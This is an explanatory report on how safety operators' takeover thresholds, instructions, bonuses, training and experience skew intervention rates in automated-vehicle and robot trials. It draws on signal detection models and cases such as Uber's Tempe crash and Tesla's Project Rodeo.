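# How safety operators' takeover decisions distort intervention rates in vehicle and robot testing

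## What an intervention rate measures and where the operator enters

In tests of automated vehicles and robots, an intervention rate is the number of times a human supervisor takes control from the machine or stops it, divided by the distance, time or number of trials supervised. Developers use it to track progress between software versions, and outsiders use it to rank companies, taking a lower rate as a sign of a more capable machine. But the rate also depends on the supervisor, because a person decides on most interventions and people differ in how much apparent danger they tolerate before acting. Two supervisors in the same car on the same road can produce different rates, and a change of supervisors can be mistaken for a change in the car.

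Car companies call this person a safety driver or test driver, and robot laboratories often say teleoperator. "Safety operator" covers them all.

### How a supervised trial works

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical small road trial. A converted Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving system, made 26 rides on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. Three people supervised each ride: a safety driver who could take over at any moment, a software operator who started and monitored the driving system, and a remote operator who could disengage the van or guide it.

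The team counted every unplanned event in which the safety driver or the remote operator took manual control to change the van's steering or speed. They recorded 30 such events over 236 km of automated driving, or 0.127 per km (about 205 per 1,000 miles).

Companies often invert the rate and report miles per intervention. Waymo (2019) gave its 2017 figure both ways, as 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles and as one every 5,595 miles. The same improvement from 2017 to 2018 was a 50% fall in the first form and a 96% rise in the second.

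Robot trials follow the same pattern with shorter runs, and the unit of exposure is usually an attempt at a task. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), the operator has a set of motorised "leader" arms that copy the posture the robot's software is aiming for. Touching a grip gives the operator command of the whole robot. Letting go returns command to the software, which makes a new plan from where the operator left off. The corrections then serve as training data for the next version. Even leaving the operator's influence aside, the size of the improvement depends on how it is measured. Over four rounds, averaged across eight tasks, takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4%, the share of running time under human control by 69.5%, and the seconds of human control per attempt by 72.0%.

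### Who ends automated operation

A disengagement is any end to automated operation, whether the vehicle or a person initiates it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In a passive disengagement, the vehicle detects a fault or a dangerous situation and initiates the handover. In an active disengagement, the driver takes over even though the vehicle has detected no problem. Only active disengagements count as interventions in this report. Some researchers add a third kind, the planned disengagement, in which testers cause a fault on purpose.

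It matters whether the monitoring software or the operator triggers an intervention, because they use different alarm levels. The software's level is the same in every car running that version, and an engineer can look it up. The operator's level is a personal judgment that isn't written down and can vary from one operator to another.

In California, whose reporting rules used the word "disengagement" until 2026, most reported disengagements were active, meaning that the driver initiated them. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, found that drivers initiated 89% of the 8,216 disengagements reported for 2022 and 84% of the 6,562 reported for 2023. Many of these takeovers were purely precautionary, because companies had told drivers to disengage if they had any doubt. Apple filed about 73% of the 2022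 reports and 49% of the 2023 ones, so the percentages should not be read as an industry average. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016 in which operators initiated only about half of the disengagements.

### The operator as a confound

A confound is a further factor that affects an outcome and also differs between the things under comparison, so that its effect mixes with theirs. If a hospital gives a new drug mostly to its younger patients, their recovery rate reflects both the drug and their age, and nobody can read the drug's share off the total. In a supervised trial the operator plays the part of the patients' age. To see how, call a situation doubtful if an attentive person might wonder whether the machine will cope. Then:

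*intervention rate = doubtful situations per mile × share of them in which the operator intervenes*

An intervention rate is the number of doubtful situations per mile multiplied by the share in which the operator takes over. The machine's errors and the exposure (which roads, what weather, how much traffic) determine how often doubtful situations arise. The share depends on the operator's takeover threshold, the level of perceived danger at which that person acts. The trial log records only the product, so ten interventions per 1,000 miles could mean 100 doubtful situations with an operator who acts on one in ten, or 20 with an operator who acts on half of them.

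RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) calls disengagements an imperfect measure because drivers differ in their aversion to risk and get different instructions from their companies. Operators also affect crash rates. Song and colleagues point out that crash rates from supervised testing do not reflect the automated system's own safety, because human operators were still intervening.

A small study by Ai and colleagues hints at how large the operator effect can be. Three people with different amounts of teleoperation experience each supervised a robot arm hanging mugs on a rack, in rounds of 25 attempts. At the start, the share of running time under human control was 16.1% for one person, 16.4% for another and 34.6% for the third, about twice as high, on one task with one kind of robot. This is only suggestive, because three people are very few, the robot's software may not have been identical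 for all of them at the outset, and a person who corrects slowly holds control for longer without stepping in any more often.

### A model of the decision to take over

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard model for yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies it to airport screening. Each image gives the screener some amount of evidence that a bag contains a forbidden item. The evidence is noisy, so a harmless bag sometimes looks more suspicious than a dangerous one. The screener sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and reports a forbidden item whenever the evidence exceeds it.

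The safety operator can be modeled in the same way as the screener. Each doubtful situation produces some degree of perceived danger, *x*, and the operator intervenes when *x* exceeds a threshold, *c*. Suppose that a vehicle meets 100 doubtful situations in 1,000 miles and that, without intervention, 5 would end in a collision and 95 would resolve harmlessly. Suppose also that perceived danger follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for the harmless situations and 2 for the dangerous ones.

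An operator with a threshold of 1.5 intervenes in 6.3 of the 95 harmless situations, because 6.7% of the area under a normal curve centred on 0 lies above 1.5. The same operator intervenes in 3.5 of the 5 dangerous situations, because 69% of the area under a curve centred on 2 lies above 1.5. The operator therefore intervenes 9.8 times in total and fails to prevent 1.5 collisions. The remaining rows show the same calculation for two other operators. Precautionary interventions are those in situations the machine would have handled without harm.

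| Threshold *c* | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Of these, precautionary | Missed collisions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 0.8 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 102 |
| 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 469 |

The vehicle is the same in every row, but it looks nine times better in the last row than in the first when measured by miles per intervention. The operator in the last row misses most of the collisions.

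A good vehicle can even have a higher intervention rate than a bad one. If the car were completely repaired, so that all 100 doubtful situations would resolve themselves, it would still have 15.9 interventions per 1,000 miles under the operator with a threshold of 1.0. That is more than seven times the faulty car's rate under the operator with a threshold of 2.5.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the first operator is too nervous. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and on the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. Let *V* be the cost of a missed collision, counted in needless takeovers. In the example harmless situations outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1, and the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

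*c\** = 1 + ½ ln(19 / *V*)

A threshold of 1.0 is therefore right if a collision is 19 times as bad as a needless takeover. A threshold of 2.5 is right only if a collision is slightly *less* bad than a needless takeover, which is implausible. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad (*V* = 1,000), the best threshold drops to about −1, and the operator should step in on about 84 of the 100 occasions. A well-run trial on public roads should therefore produce many precautionary interventions, and a low intervention rate is not evidence of good supervision.

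The formula also implies that rates are hard to compare over time, because the operator's best threshold changes as the vehicle improves. Suppose the vehicle improves so that only 1 doubtful situation in 100 is dangerous, while *V* stays at 19. If the operator's threshold stays at 1.0, the rate falls from 19.3 to 16.5. But the best threshold is now about 1.8, and an operator who adopts it intervenes only 3.9 times. Most of the apparent progress then comes from the operator's adjustment to the better vehicle. Zhao and colleagues expect something similar on real roads. They think software improvements are likely to make drivers less ready to believe that a situation needs them, and so less able to trigger disengagements when they should.

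### Threshold and sensitivity

An operator can also be bad at telling the two kinds of situation apart. This ability is called sensitivity, and it is usually measured by *d′*, the distance between the means of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. In the example, *d′* is 2, and moving the threshold does not change it.

Tiredness might blur the operator's perception. If the standard deviation doubles to 2, *d′* falls to 1. With the threshold still at 1.5, interventions rise from 9.8 to 24.5 per 1,000 miles, because many more harmless situations look alarming. Missed collisions also rise, from 1.5 to 2.0. Someone who saw only the intervention rate would probably think the operator was being more cautious.

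Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that when people detect fewer targets as a sustained-attention experiment goes on, their sensitivity may have declined or their criterion may have risen, and the detection rate alone cannot separate the two. False alarms can help separate them because they increase when sensitivity declines and decrease when the criterion rises. This method fails if false alarms are close to zero from the start, since they then have no room to fall.

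With complete records, an analyst can calculate *d′* from the share of dangerous situations in which the operator intervened (the hit rate) and the share of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). The analyst converts each rate into its position on the standard normal curve and subtracts the second position from the first. For the operator at 1.5, the positions are 0.5 and −1.5, and the difference is the *d′* of 2 assumed in the example. The false-alarm rate alone is enough to recover the threshold. But a trial log lists the moments when the operator acted and usually omits the doubtful moments when the operator watched and did nothing. Without those, the analyst doesn't know the total number of dangerous or harmless situations and can't calculate either rate.

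### How much danger, and how late

So far each situation has had a single value of *x*, but real situations unfold over seconds. An operator can take over late because they see the danger early and are willing to let it grow, or because they would act on very little danger but are slow to notice it or to move.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, tested this in a driving simulator. Participants supervised an automated car on a bend. Without warning, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The researchers varied the size of the error, which changed how long the driver had before the car would leave the road, and recorded how much of that time was left at the takeover.

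A driver who tolerates a fixed amount of danger should always take over with the same time remaining, however quickly the car drifts, while a driver who responds after a fixed delay should gain a full second of margin for every extra second available. The participants fell between these predictions. Each extra second available added about 0.36 seconds to their margin, because they also responded about 0.64 seconds later. One explanation is that drivers accumulate evidence, so that a small error over a long time counts as much as a large error over a short one. *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation* (Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, 2021) compares this explanation with a fixed threshold.

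Slow reactions lower the intervention rate much as a high threshold for intervening does. If a situation that looks dangerous resolves itself in two seconds, an operator who needs three seconds to react will not intervene, and the count will be lower. The remedies differ, because telling operators to be more careful may do little for someone who reacts late because of poor attention.

Some operators deliberately wait before intervening. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes one novice supervisor who gave an exploring robot time to recover before stepping in. Others stepped in when the robot had stopped or when a wall or narrow passage seemed likely to trap it. For a slow indoor robot, *x* is often closer to perceived failure than to perceived danger.

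The simulator data also suggest that an operator's threshold is better thought of as an average with a good deal of scatter around it than as a fixed trait. Trial-to-trial variation within the same person made up about 61% of the spread in predicted takeover margins, and differences between people made up about 35%. Mole and colleagues had a fairly small sample and tested a single type of failure, so the exact split may not apply to professional operators on real roads.

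### Limits of the model

Nobody can observe *x*. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* makes this point even about simple laboratory stimuli, where the experimenter knows which stimulus was on the screen. Researchers infer thresholds from behaviour, and the inference depends on the assumed shape of the curves. The assumption of equal spread is weak. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that responses in detection experiments often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent. The same probably holds on the road, because near-collisions come in many forms. Unequal spread would change the numbers in the table but not their direction, because a higher threshold means fewer interventions and more misses whatever the shape of the curves.

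Some interventions have little to do with how much danger an operator will tolerate. In the trial by Seegert and colleagues, six of the 30 interventions occurred because vehicles were standing in the travel lane and the van, which had stopped safely, could not drive around them on its own. Any operator would have intervened eventually, so differences between operators affect only part of the total.

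The hardest problem is that engineers often can't know whether an intervention was needed, because once the operator has braked, the machine's own next move never happens. They can estimate it, for instance by replaying the scene in simulation, or an expert can review the recordings. Seegert and colleagues reviewed recordings and judged six interventions unnecessary, five of them as the van approached objects it had already detected and one at a traffic-light stop line. Excluding those six lowers the rate from 0.127 to 0.102 per km. But the team had a separate class for cases in which the van briefly misbehaved and would probably have recovered, and those interventions were also precautionary. An annotator decided from the data whether the van would probably have recovered or needed rescuing, without the driver's account of what had seemed wrong. The researchers call the classification subjective.

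That review had 30 events to examine, but a missed danger may produce no event at all. Zhao and colleagues describe situations that neither the vehicle nor the driver recognises as dangerous and that pass without consequence by luck. These situations leave no takeover in the log and make the intervention rate look better.

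## Establish what operators were told to do

An operator's takeover threshold depends partly on temperament, but the employer sets much of it. A company can tell its operators to take over at the first doubt, as some companies testing in California did, or to wait until a crash is about to happen. Such an instruction shifts the threshold for the whole fleet, which changes the intervention rate even if the software stays the same. Anyone comparing two rates therefore needs to know what each company told its operators.

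Operators learn what to do from written rules, but also from trainers, from what supervisors praise or criticise after a shift, and from the numbers that management cares about. Uber's former self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, is an unusually well documented case because federal investigators reviewed its procedures after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

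### Uber's two takeover rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the takeover rule differently in two documents. According to a footnote in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the unit expected operators to intervene only if circumstances were "truly collision-imminent", and not because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. A supporting document from the same investigation, NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, describes a much wider rule, under which operators had to take control if the car ran a red light, encroached into another lane, left the intended route or made any unsafe manoeuvre.

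These rules would produce very different counts for the same software. Suppose that over 1,000 miles it leaves its route 12 times, drifts into another lane 20 times, starts to run a red light 3 times and heads for a collision 5 times, with no overlap. An operator who follows the wide rule would intervene 40 times, or once every 25 miles, while one who follows the footnote would intervene 5 times, or once every 200 miles.

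The wide rule raises the count partly by lowering the threshold, because operators now take over when a car drifts over a lane line and not only when it is about to hit something. The rule also adds events unrelated to danger, such as a wrong turn that is safe. An analyst with a good log can remove the wrong turns afterwards but can't undo the lower threshold in the same way, because once the operator has corrected a drift, it is hard to know whether it would have become a near-collision.

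The conflict between the documents may be smaller than it looks. The footnote belongs to a passage on emergencies and may apply only to them. Uber defined emergencies as situations where only very hard or very abrupt braking would prevent a collision (a deceleration above 7 m/s², or about 0.7 g, was enough to qualify). The operating procedures that NTSB summarised in the main text fall somewhere in between. Operators had to intervene "in emergency situations to avoid collisions" and to report other unusual behaviour on a tablet. An operator who followed only those procedures could reasonably have let the car take a wrong turn and then reported it.

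The tablet is the best clue to actual practice. When an operator took over, it showed two icons for 10 seconds. "Critical" meant the operator had reacted to a potentially hazardous situation. "Autonomy" meant the situation was not hazardous and, usually, that the car had done something odd. Operators were supposed to press one if they could, then pull over or finish the route before reporting to a supervisor. Uber probably expected plenty of milder takeovers, because the "Autonomy" icon would have been of little use if operators were meant to intervene only in the last moment before a crash. In an earlier phase of testing, Uber was already counting critical interventions separately. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* lists three measures: miles between all interventions, miles between "critical" ones, and miles between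 "bad experiences" such as harsh braking.

Tags make a count easier to interpret, but the instruction still affects the results. If the car drifts towards a cyclist, an operator who takes over at the start of the drift has seen a car behaving oddly and presses "Autonomy", while one who waits another second and a half has had a fright and presses "Critical". A rule to take over early therefore raises the total and also moves events out of the critical column. The operator also has to choose an icon within ten seconds, just after starting to drive by hand.

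The 254 operators in Tempe may well have understood these instructions differently from one another. They worked in ten shift teams under 16 supervisors, with a daily briefing on new software and a debrief of 10 to 15 minutes after each shift. NTSB found that the unit had no standard operating procedure for safety. A supervisor who asks "why did you take over there?" every evening can raise a team's threshold for taking over, even if the rule stays the same. If a company keeps notes of its debriefs, they are worth requesting. Uber had little evidence of how closely operators followed its procedures, because supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing cameras.

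The machine's behaviour is also relevant, because Uber's software had its own waiting rule. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, partly in case the hazard resolved itself or proved false, and partly to let the operator take control. It did not alert the operator when that second began. At 45 mph, the unit's top test speed, a car travels 66 feet in one second.

The engineers who limited the car's emergency manoeuvres were counting on the operator to take over promptly. Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees in 2018, saw an email in which several engineers argued that these manoeuvres were themselves risky if the operator did not take over in time, and that it was better to suppress them. An operator who waits until a collision is imminent is a poor match for this software, because there may be a moment when neither acts. The emergency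 logic also affects the intervention count, because a car that brakes hard by itself spares its operator some interventions that an operator at another company has to make.

### Targets and bonuses

A company can tell operators to take over freely and still discourage them from doing it. Uber acknowledged this in its November 2018 safety report, writing that some of its ways of measuring progress had created "perverse incentives", as quoted by Business Insider. Like the rest of the industry, Uber's self-driving unit had treated the miles a car drove without human help as a sign of how capable it was. If managers focus too much on that figure, employees may feel pressure not to take control even when they should. Brad Templeton, who had earlier advised the unit, also noted in *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* that Uber now agreed that bad metrics, such as pure disengagement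 counts, could reward the wrong things.

CityLab (2018), drawing on a New York Times article about leaked company documents, reported that Uber had switched much of its fleet from carrying passengers to simply driving, so that operators would focus on "accumulating miles and gathering data". The fleet had driven one million automated miles by September 2017 and two million by December. Several employees also told Business Insider that Uber paid bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not the testing had been careful. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had recently abolished them.

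The operators' own bonus is evidence against direct pressure. According to the NTSB, Uber based it on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which refers to miles or interventions. The disciplinary scheme may even have encouraged early takeovers. It listed running a red light as a serious infraction, and a further infraction within 90 days could lead to dismissal. An operator who wasn't sure whether this covered the software's driving would have been wise to brake. The evidence that metrics put pressure on operators is therefore limited to Uber's admission and what employees said about the culture around the operators. Neither shows how many interventions the pressure suppressed, if any.

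Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, made a broader accusation that companies inflate their miles per disengagement to look more advanced (The Truth About Cars, *Uber Whistleblower*, 2019). Days before the crash, he had warned Uber about its operators' training. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating disengagements per mile as a safety indicator creates an incentive to improve the number instead of safety. This number is also easier to distort than most because an operator can improve it by not taking over.

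Uber's internal audit after the crash recommended new performance metrics for operators that would reward safety. The company also promised better measures of the cars. In its safety report, it called for "tractable, credible metrics", though Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) points out that Uber did not fully develop a framework of its own. Koopman (2018), in *Uber ATG Safety Report*, asked for regular public reports on whether the operators were following their procedures, which would be more useful to an outsider trying to interpret an intervention rate.

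### Project Rodeo

Tesla test drivers say their trainers and supervisors explicitly asked them to take over late. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarises interviews with nine current and former test drivers and three engineers, which Business Insider published in October 2024. The drivers belonged to Project Rodeo, whose teams tested the limits of Tesla's driver-assistance software on public roads. The "golden manual" team drove strictly by the rules with no assistance switched on. The "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision.

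Drivers said supervisors would tell them they had taken over too soon, even when the situation had become uncomfortable. John Bernal, a former test driver, described being trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. Another recalled that the car came within three feet of a cyclist before he hit the brakes, and that his trainer called the late reaction "perfect". Some drivers outside the critical intervention team also felt they had to let risky situations continue, or even create them, to keep their jobs.

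The engineers wanted drivers to wait because an early takeover hides what the software would have done. One former engineer said that when drivers keep intervening too early, the team never sees what would explain the car's decision. If the driver waits, the software either recovers or visibly fails, and the engineers can use either result.

Most of the people interviewed were anonymous, and former employees who talk to reporters may be unhappier than those who don't. But the drivers and engineers gave matching accounts of what supervisors wanted and why, so the rule about taking over late is quite credible. None of those interviewed had been in a crash involving the software, but this is only weak evidence that late takeovers are safe, since the group is small and collisions are rare. Later reporting adds little about instructions. Former Tesla employees told Reuters (2026) about clips of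 drivers taking over, apparently at the last moment, but those drivers may have been customers.

A rate from the critical intervention team could come out high or low. The team waits before taking over, which reduces the number of interventions. But Tesla also used certain drives to expose the software to pedestrians, cyclists and people in wheelchairs, which raises the number of doubtful situations per mile. An outsider who knew only about the instruction to take over late could easily correct the rate in the wrong direction.

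Bernal's white line is better than Uber's wording in one respect: anybody can see it. Two operators with that instruction would brake at nearly the same moment, and an engineer could check both against the video. Under Uber's "truly collision-imminent" wording, each operator has to decide what counts as imminent. Many early rules are just as loose. *TreeIRL* (2025), a paper that includes road tests of driving software, counts any takeover "due to unsafe AV behavior" and lets the team on board judge what was unsafe. It records slow and jerky driving separately, though, so complaints about comfort don't inflate the safety count. Under a loose rule, the intervention rate depends more on the temperaments of the operators who happened to be on shift.

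### What two more seconds do to the count

A small change in timing can have a large effect. Suppose that 100 doubtful situations arise in 1,000 miles and that, in each second, 30% of those still unresolved resolve themselves, because the other car moves off or the software corrects its course. An operator who acts at once intervenes 100 times. One who waits a second finds 70 situations left. After another second 70% of those remain, which is 49. In general

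*interventions = N × (1 − r)^t*

where *N* is the number of doubtful situations, *r* is the share that resolves each second and *t* is the extra waiting time in seconds. Waiting two more seconds leaves 49% of the interventions with no change in the software. Miles per intervention rise from 10 to 20.4, and an outsider would think that the car had become twice as good.

This slightly overstates the benefit of waiting, because truly dangerous situations don't resolve themselves. The next calculation assumes that 5 of the 100 situations would end in a collision and that only the other 95 resolve themselves, at 30% per second.

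| Extra wait | Harmless situations left | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Miles per intervention | Share that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 second | 66.5 | 71.5 | 14 | 7% |
| 2 seconds | 46.6 | 51.6 | 19 | 10% |
| 4 seconds | 22.8 | 27.8 | 36 | 18% |

The table also assumes that the operator still prevents all five collisions, which becomes less plausible with each row. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. A rule that delayed takeover by two seconds could have used up all of that time.

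A reviewer may be able to detect a change in instructions from the last column. When operators wait longer, they make fewer harmless interventions but still make the dangerous ones, so the total falls while dangerous interventions stay at five per 1,000 miles. Better software would normally reduce both. If a company's total halves within a few months but its dangerous interventions don't fall, its operators may have begun to wait longer. But an update that fixed only minor faults could produce the same pattern. The reviewer also has to grade the danger from recordings or simulation, because operators' own tags depend on when they took over.

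The 30% is an assumption, and a constant rate is a simplification. The situations that resolve easily disappear first, so each further second removes a smaller share of those left. If half of the 100 situations resolve at 50% per second and the other half at 10%, 70 are left after one second, the same as at a constant 30%, but 53 are left after two seconds instead of 49, and 36 after four instead of 24.

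An evaluator can also calculate how much extra waiting would explain a given difference between two rates. If 30% of unresolved situations resolve each second (*r* = 30%), waiting 1.9 seconds longer halves the count. If only 10% do, it takes 6.6 seconds, and few operators on a public road would wait that long. So if a rate has halved and situations resolve slowly, a new instruction on timing is an unlikely explanation. An evaluator can get a rough value for *r* by simulating what would have happened if operators hadn't taken over in past cases.

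### Why an early rule and a late rule can both be legitimate

The argument for a low takeover threshold on public roads, so that operators intervene early, is that a missed collision can kill someone who never agreed to take part in a test, whereas a needless takeover only loses the company some data.

Simulation can recover some of the lost data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles, and for each disengagement the company simulated what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. It published the cases in which the simulated car made contact with another road user, along with the real collisions. This largely answers the Tesla engineers' complaint, because engineers can still estimate the outcome when operators take over early. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted,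 and a small developer may not have a good enough simulator.

Telling operators to wait can improve safety as well as data, because taking over carries its own danger. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver who took control after a car on the left moved abruptly towards the Waymo vehicle. The collision that followed, under manual control, injured a motorcyclist. NTSB's list of Uber's earlier incidents includes an operator who took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the software handles a certain kind of situation better than a startled human does, telling operators not to take over in that situation may prevent crashes.

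Waiting to take over also carries little risk where a failure would do little harm, for example on a closed track with dummy pedestrians or with a slow indoor robot that could at worst bump into a wall. A rule that operators should take over late is much harder to defend around real cyclists, especially if simulation could answer the same question.

Either rule can produce a sound rate, but it is misleading to compare rates from different rules, or to change the rule and present the result as progress. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends looking at miles per disengagement together with miles per collision, because operators' preferences can push one down while pushing the other up. A company with a late rule might have many miles per disengagement but few miles per collision. This check works only for large fleets, because a small programme will usually have no collisions.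 *TreeIRL* treats the collision figure as useless in road tests because the safety driver always takes over first.

### Questions to ask about instructions

It is best to ask operators and managers these questions separately. Bernal said that nobody at Tesla had told him to break traffic law to collect data, but that the expectation was strongly implied, and an implied expectation won't appear in any document a manager can hand over.

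1. What is the exact wording of the takeover rule? Does it name something observable, such as a wheel on a lane line or a number of seconds to collision, or does it leave the decision to the operator?
2. Which takeovers does the rule require that have nothing to do with danger, such as wrong turns or overly slow driving, and can the log separate them from the rest?
3. When did the rule, the training script or the supervisors change, and did the intervention rate change at the same time? If the company can't provide dates, a twofold improvement could be entirely due to operators waiting a couple of seconds longer.
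4. What do supervisors say to an operator who took over too early, and what do they say to one who took over too late? If they criticise only early takeovers, the threshold will rise whatever the rule says.
5. Does anybody's bonus, promotion or contract depend on miles, interventions or milestones? The question should cover managers and engineers, because their targets reach operators through briefings and debriefs.
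6. Who decides that an intervention was serious, how soon afterwards, and from what evidence?
7. What will the machine do by itself in an emergency, and do the operators know?
8. How often does someone compare recordings of takeovers with the rule? The time left before a collision at each takeover, worked out from the vehicle's own data, is the most direct evidence of the rule that operators actually follow.

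## Compare how operators were trained and how experienced they are

Two operators with the same takeover rule can intervene at different moments if one has had more training or practice. Training can change which cues an operator watches, what they expect of the machine, how fast they act and how sure they must be before acting. Some of these changes affect sensitivity, and others affect the takeover threshold. An operator who learns that a car brakes late for red lights but always stops can tell a harmless approach from a dangerous one, which improves their sensitivity. An operator who concludes only that the car drives well will want more evidence of danger in every situation, which raises their threshold.

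Experience in traffic and experience with the machine seem to affect the intervention rate in opposite directions.

### Experience in traffic

Psychologists usually study hazard perception by showing people video of a road and timing how long they take to respond to a hazard. Novice drivers respond more slowly than experienced drivers, averaging 3.58 seconds against 1.32 in *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*.

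Novice drivers' slow responses often come after they have seen the hazard. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* cites several studies in which novices spotted hazards about as early as experienced drivers but took longer to respond, and others in which people responded faster to hazards they rated as riskier. This suggests that novices have a higher threshold for responding. *Effects of Driving Experience and Hazard Types on Hazard Detection* tested whether slow responses came from a high threshold or from low sensitivity to hazards, and attributed them to the threshold. But *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?*, with 143 participants, found that learner, novice and experienced drivers also differed in sensitivity, so experience in traffic probably changes both.

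Training can also move the threshold. *A randomised controlled trial to test the effectiveness of decision training* concerns people who judge whether older or disabled drivers are still fit to drive. After training, novice assessors recommended suspending a licence more readily. Their criterion fell from 1.30 to 0.84, and the untrained group showed no such change. If a course moved a safety operator's threshold by the same 0.46 standard deviations, from 1.5 to 1.04, the operator in the earlier example would intervene 18.3 times per 1,000 miles instead of 9.8. Assessing a licence case is slower than supervising a car, so this is only a guide to how much a modest shift could matter.

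### Experience with the machine

People who supervise robots show the opposite pattern, with novices acting first. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* tested 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices with little or no background in AI, robotics or similar simulations. Eleven intermediates knew some robotics but had never used this simulator. Five experienced participants had used it for one to five years.

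Each participant watched a tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could help it once in each by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot met obstacles, hesitated at junctions and struggled with a slope. It eventually got stuck in three of the systems, and in the fourth it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. The researchers had recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so every participant saw the same run until they intervened, and differences in when they intervened could only come from the participants.

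Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who waited until closer to the failure that the researchers had built into each tunnel. Novices' timing also varied less. The choice of tunnel had a larger effect on timing than expertise, which explained about a tenth of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between tunnels. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the published significance levels suggest, because the analysis seems to have treated all 108 runs as independent even though each participant completed four.

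Novices acted earliest, probably because the robot was delayed at several points before it really failed. A novice may mistake the first delay for a breakdown, while someone who knows the robot expects it to move again. Novices tended to say that they acted because the robot had stopped or was stuck near a wall, and one thought afterwards that they could have stepped in sooner. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it sometimes recovered in that time.

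An experienced participant described the same kind of patience in the first tunnel but doubted their timing in the second. They thought the robot would have gone back to the most efficient task by itself if they had waited longer. If so, the intervention was precautionary, at least at that moment. But the robot's recorded run in the second tunnel ended at a dead end, so waiting might only have postponed the takeover.

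The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel the robot explored. The robot covered more ground with help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone. Help from novices did not reliably improve its performance, and some novices made it worse. In the tunnel where the robot never got stuck, it did best without any help. Novices were still the most confident group, at 7.0 out of 10, against 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediates. Only 19 people answered that question, but managers should test operators rather than rely on their confidence.

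Early intervention could reflect either a low threshold or poor sensitivity. To tell which, the researchers would need to count the harmless delays that each person let pass. The study also can't show how often each group would intervene in normal work, because it allowed only one intervention per run. Novices would probably intervene more often, since they would keep stepping in during delays that the robot could have overcome.

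The results for drivers and robot supervisors are compatible, because driving experience teaches people which road situations turn out badly, while experience supervising a robot teaches them which problems it can resolve without help. A company that hires veteran drivers who have never supervised its software should therefore expect many interventions at first and fewer as the drivers learn how the car behaves. Part of that decline would come from the change in the drivers rather than from any improvement in the software.

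### Skill at the controls

Even people who are used to controlling robots may correct them badly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people familiar with teleoperation who supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They watched it from two camera angles and could take over with a 3D mouse. To judge the results, the researchers trained a reference program for each task that estimated how close the robot was to success.

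All eight people took over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The robot's latest action at those moments was about as good as its actions at other times, so people were responding more to a run of poor progress than to any single mistake, much like the tunnel supervisors. This may be partly because their task was to step in when the robot was failing or progressing too slowly.

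Stalled progress is far from a complete explanation of when people intervened. A model based on it identified 61% of the intervention moments in data the researchers had held back, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. Random guesses at the right frequency scored 8.4% on both measures. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to all eight people, so the model does not show whether some had lower thresholds for intervening than others.

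In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control. An operator who leaves the robot in a worse position may soon have to take over again, so clumsy control can raise the intervention count. Practice with the controls could therefore lower the intervention rate even if the operator's threshold for taking over stays the same.

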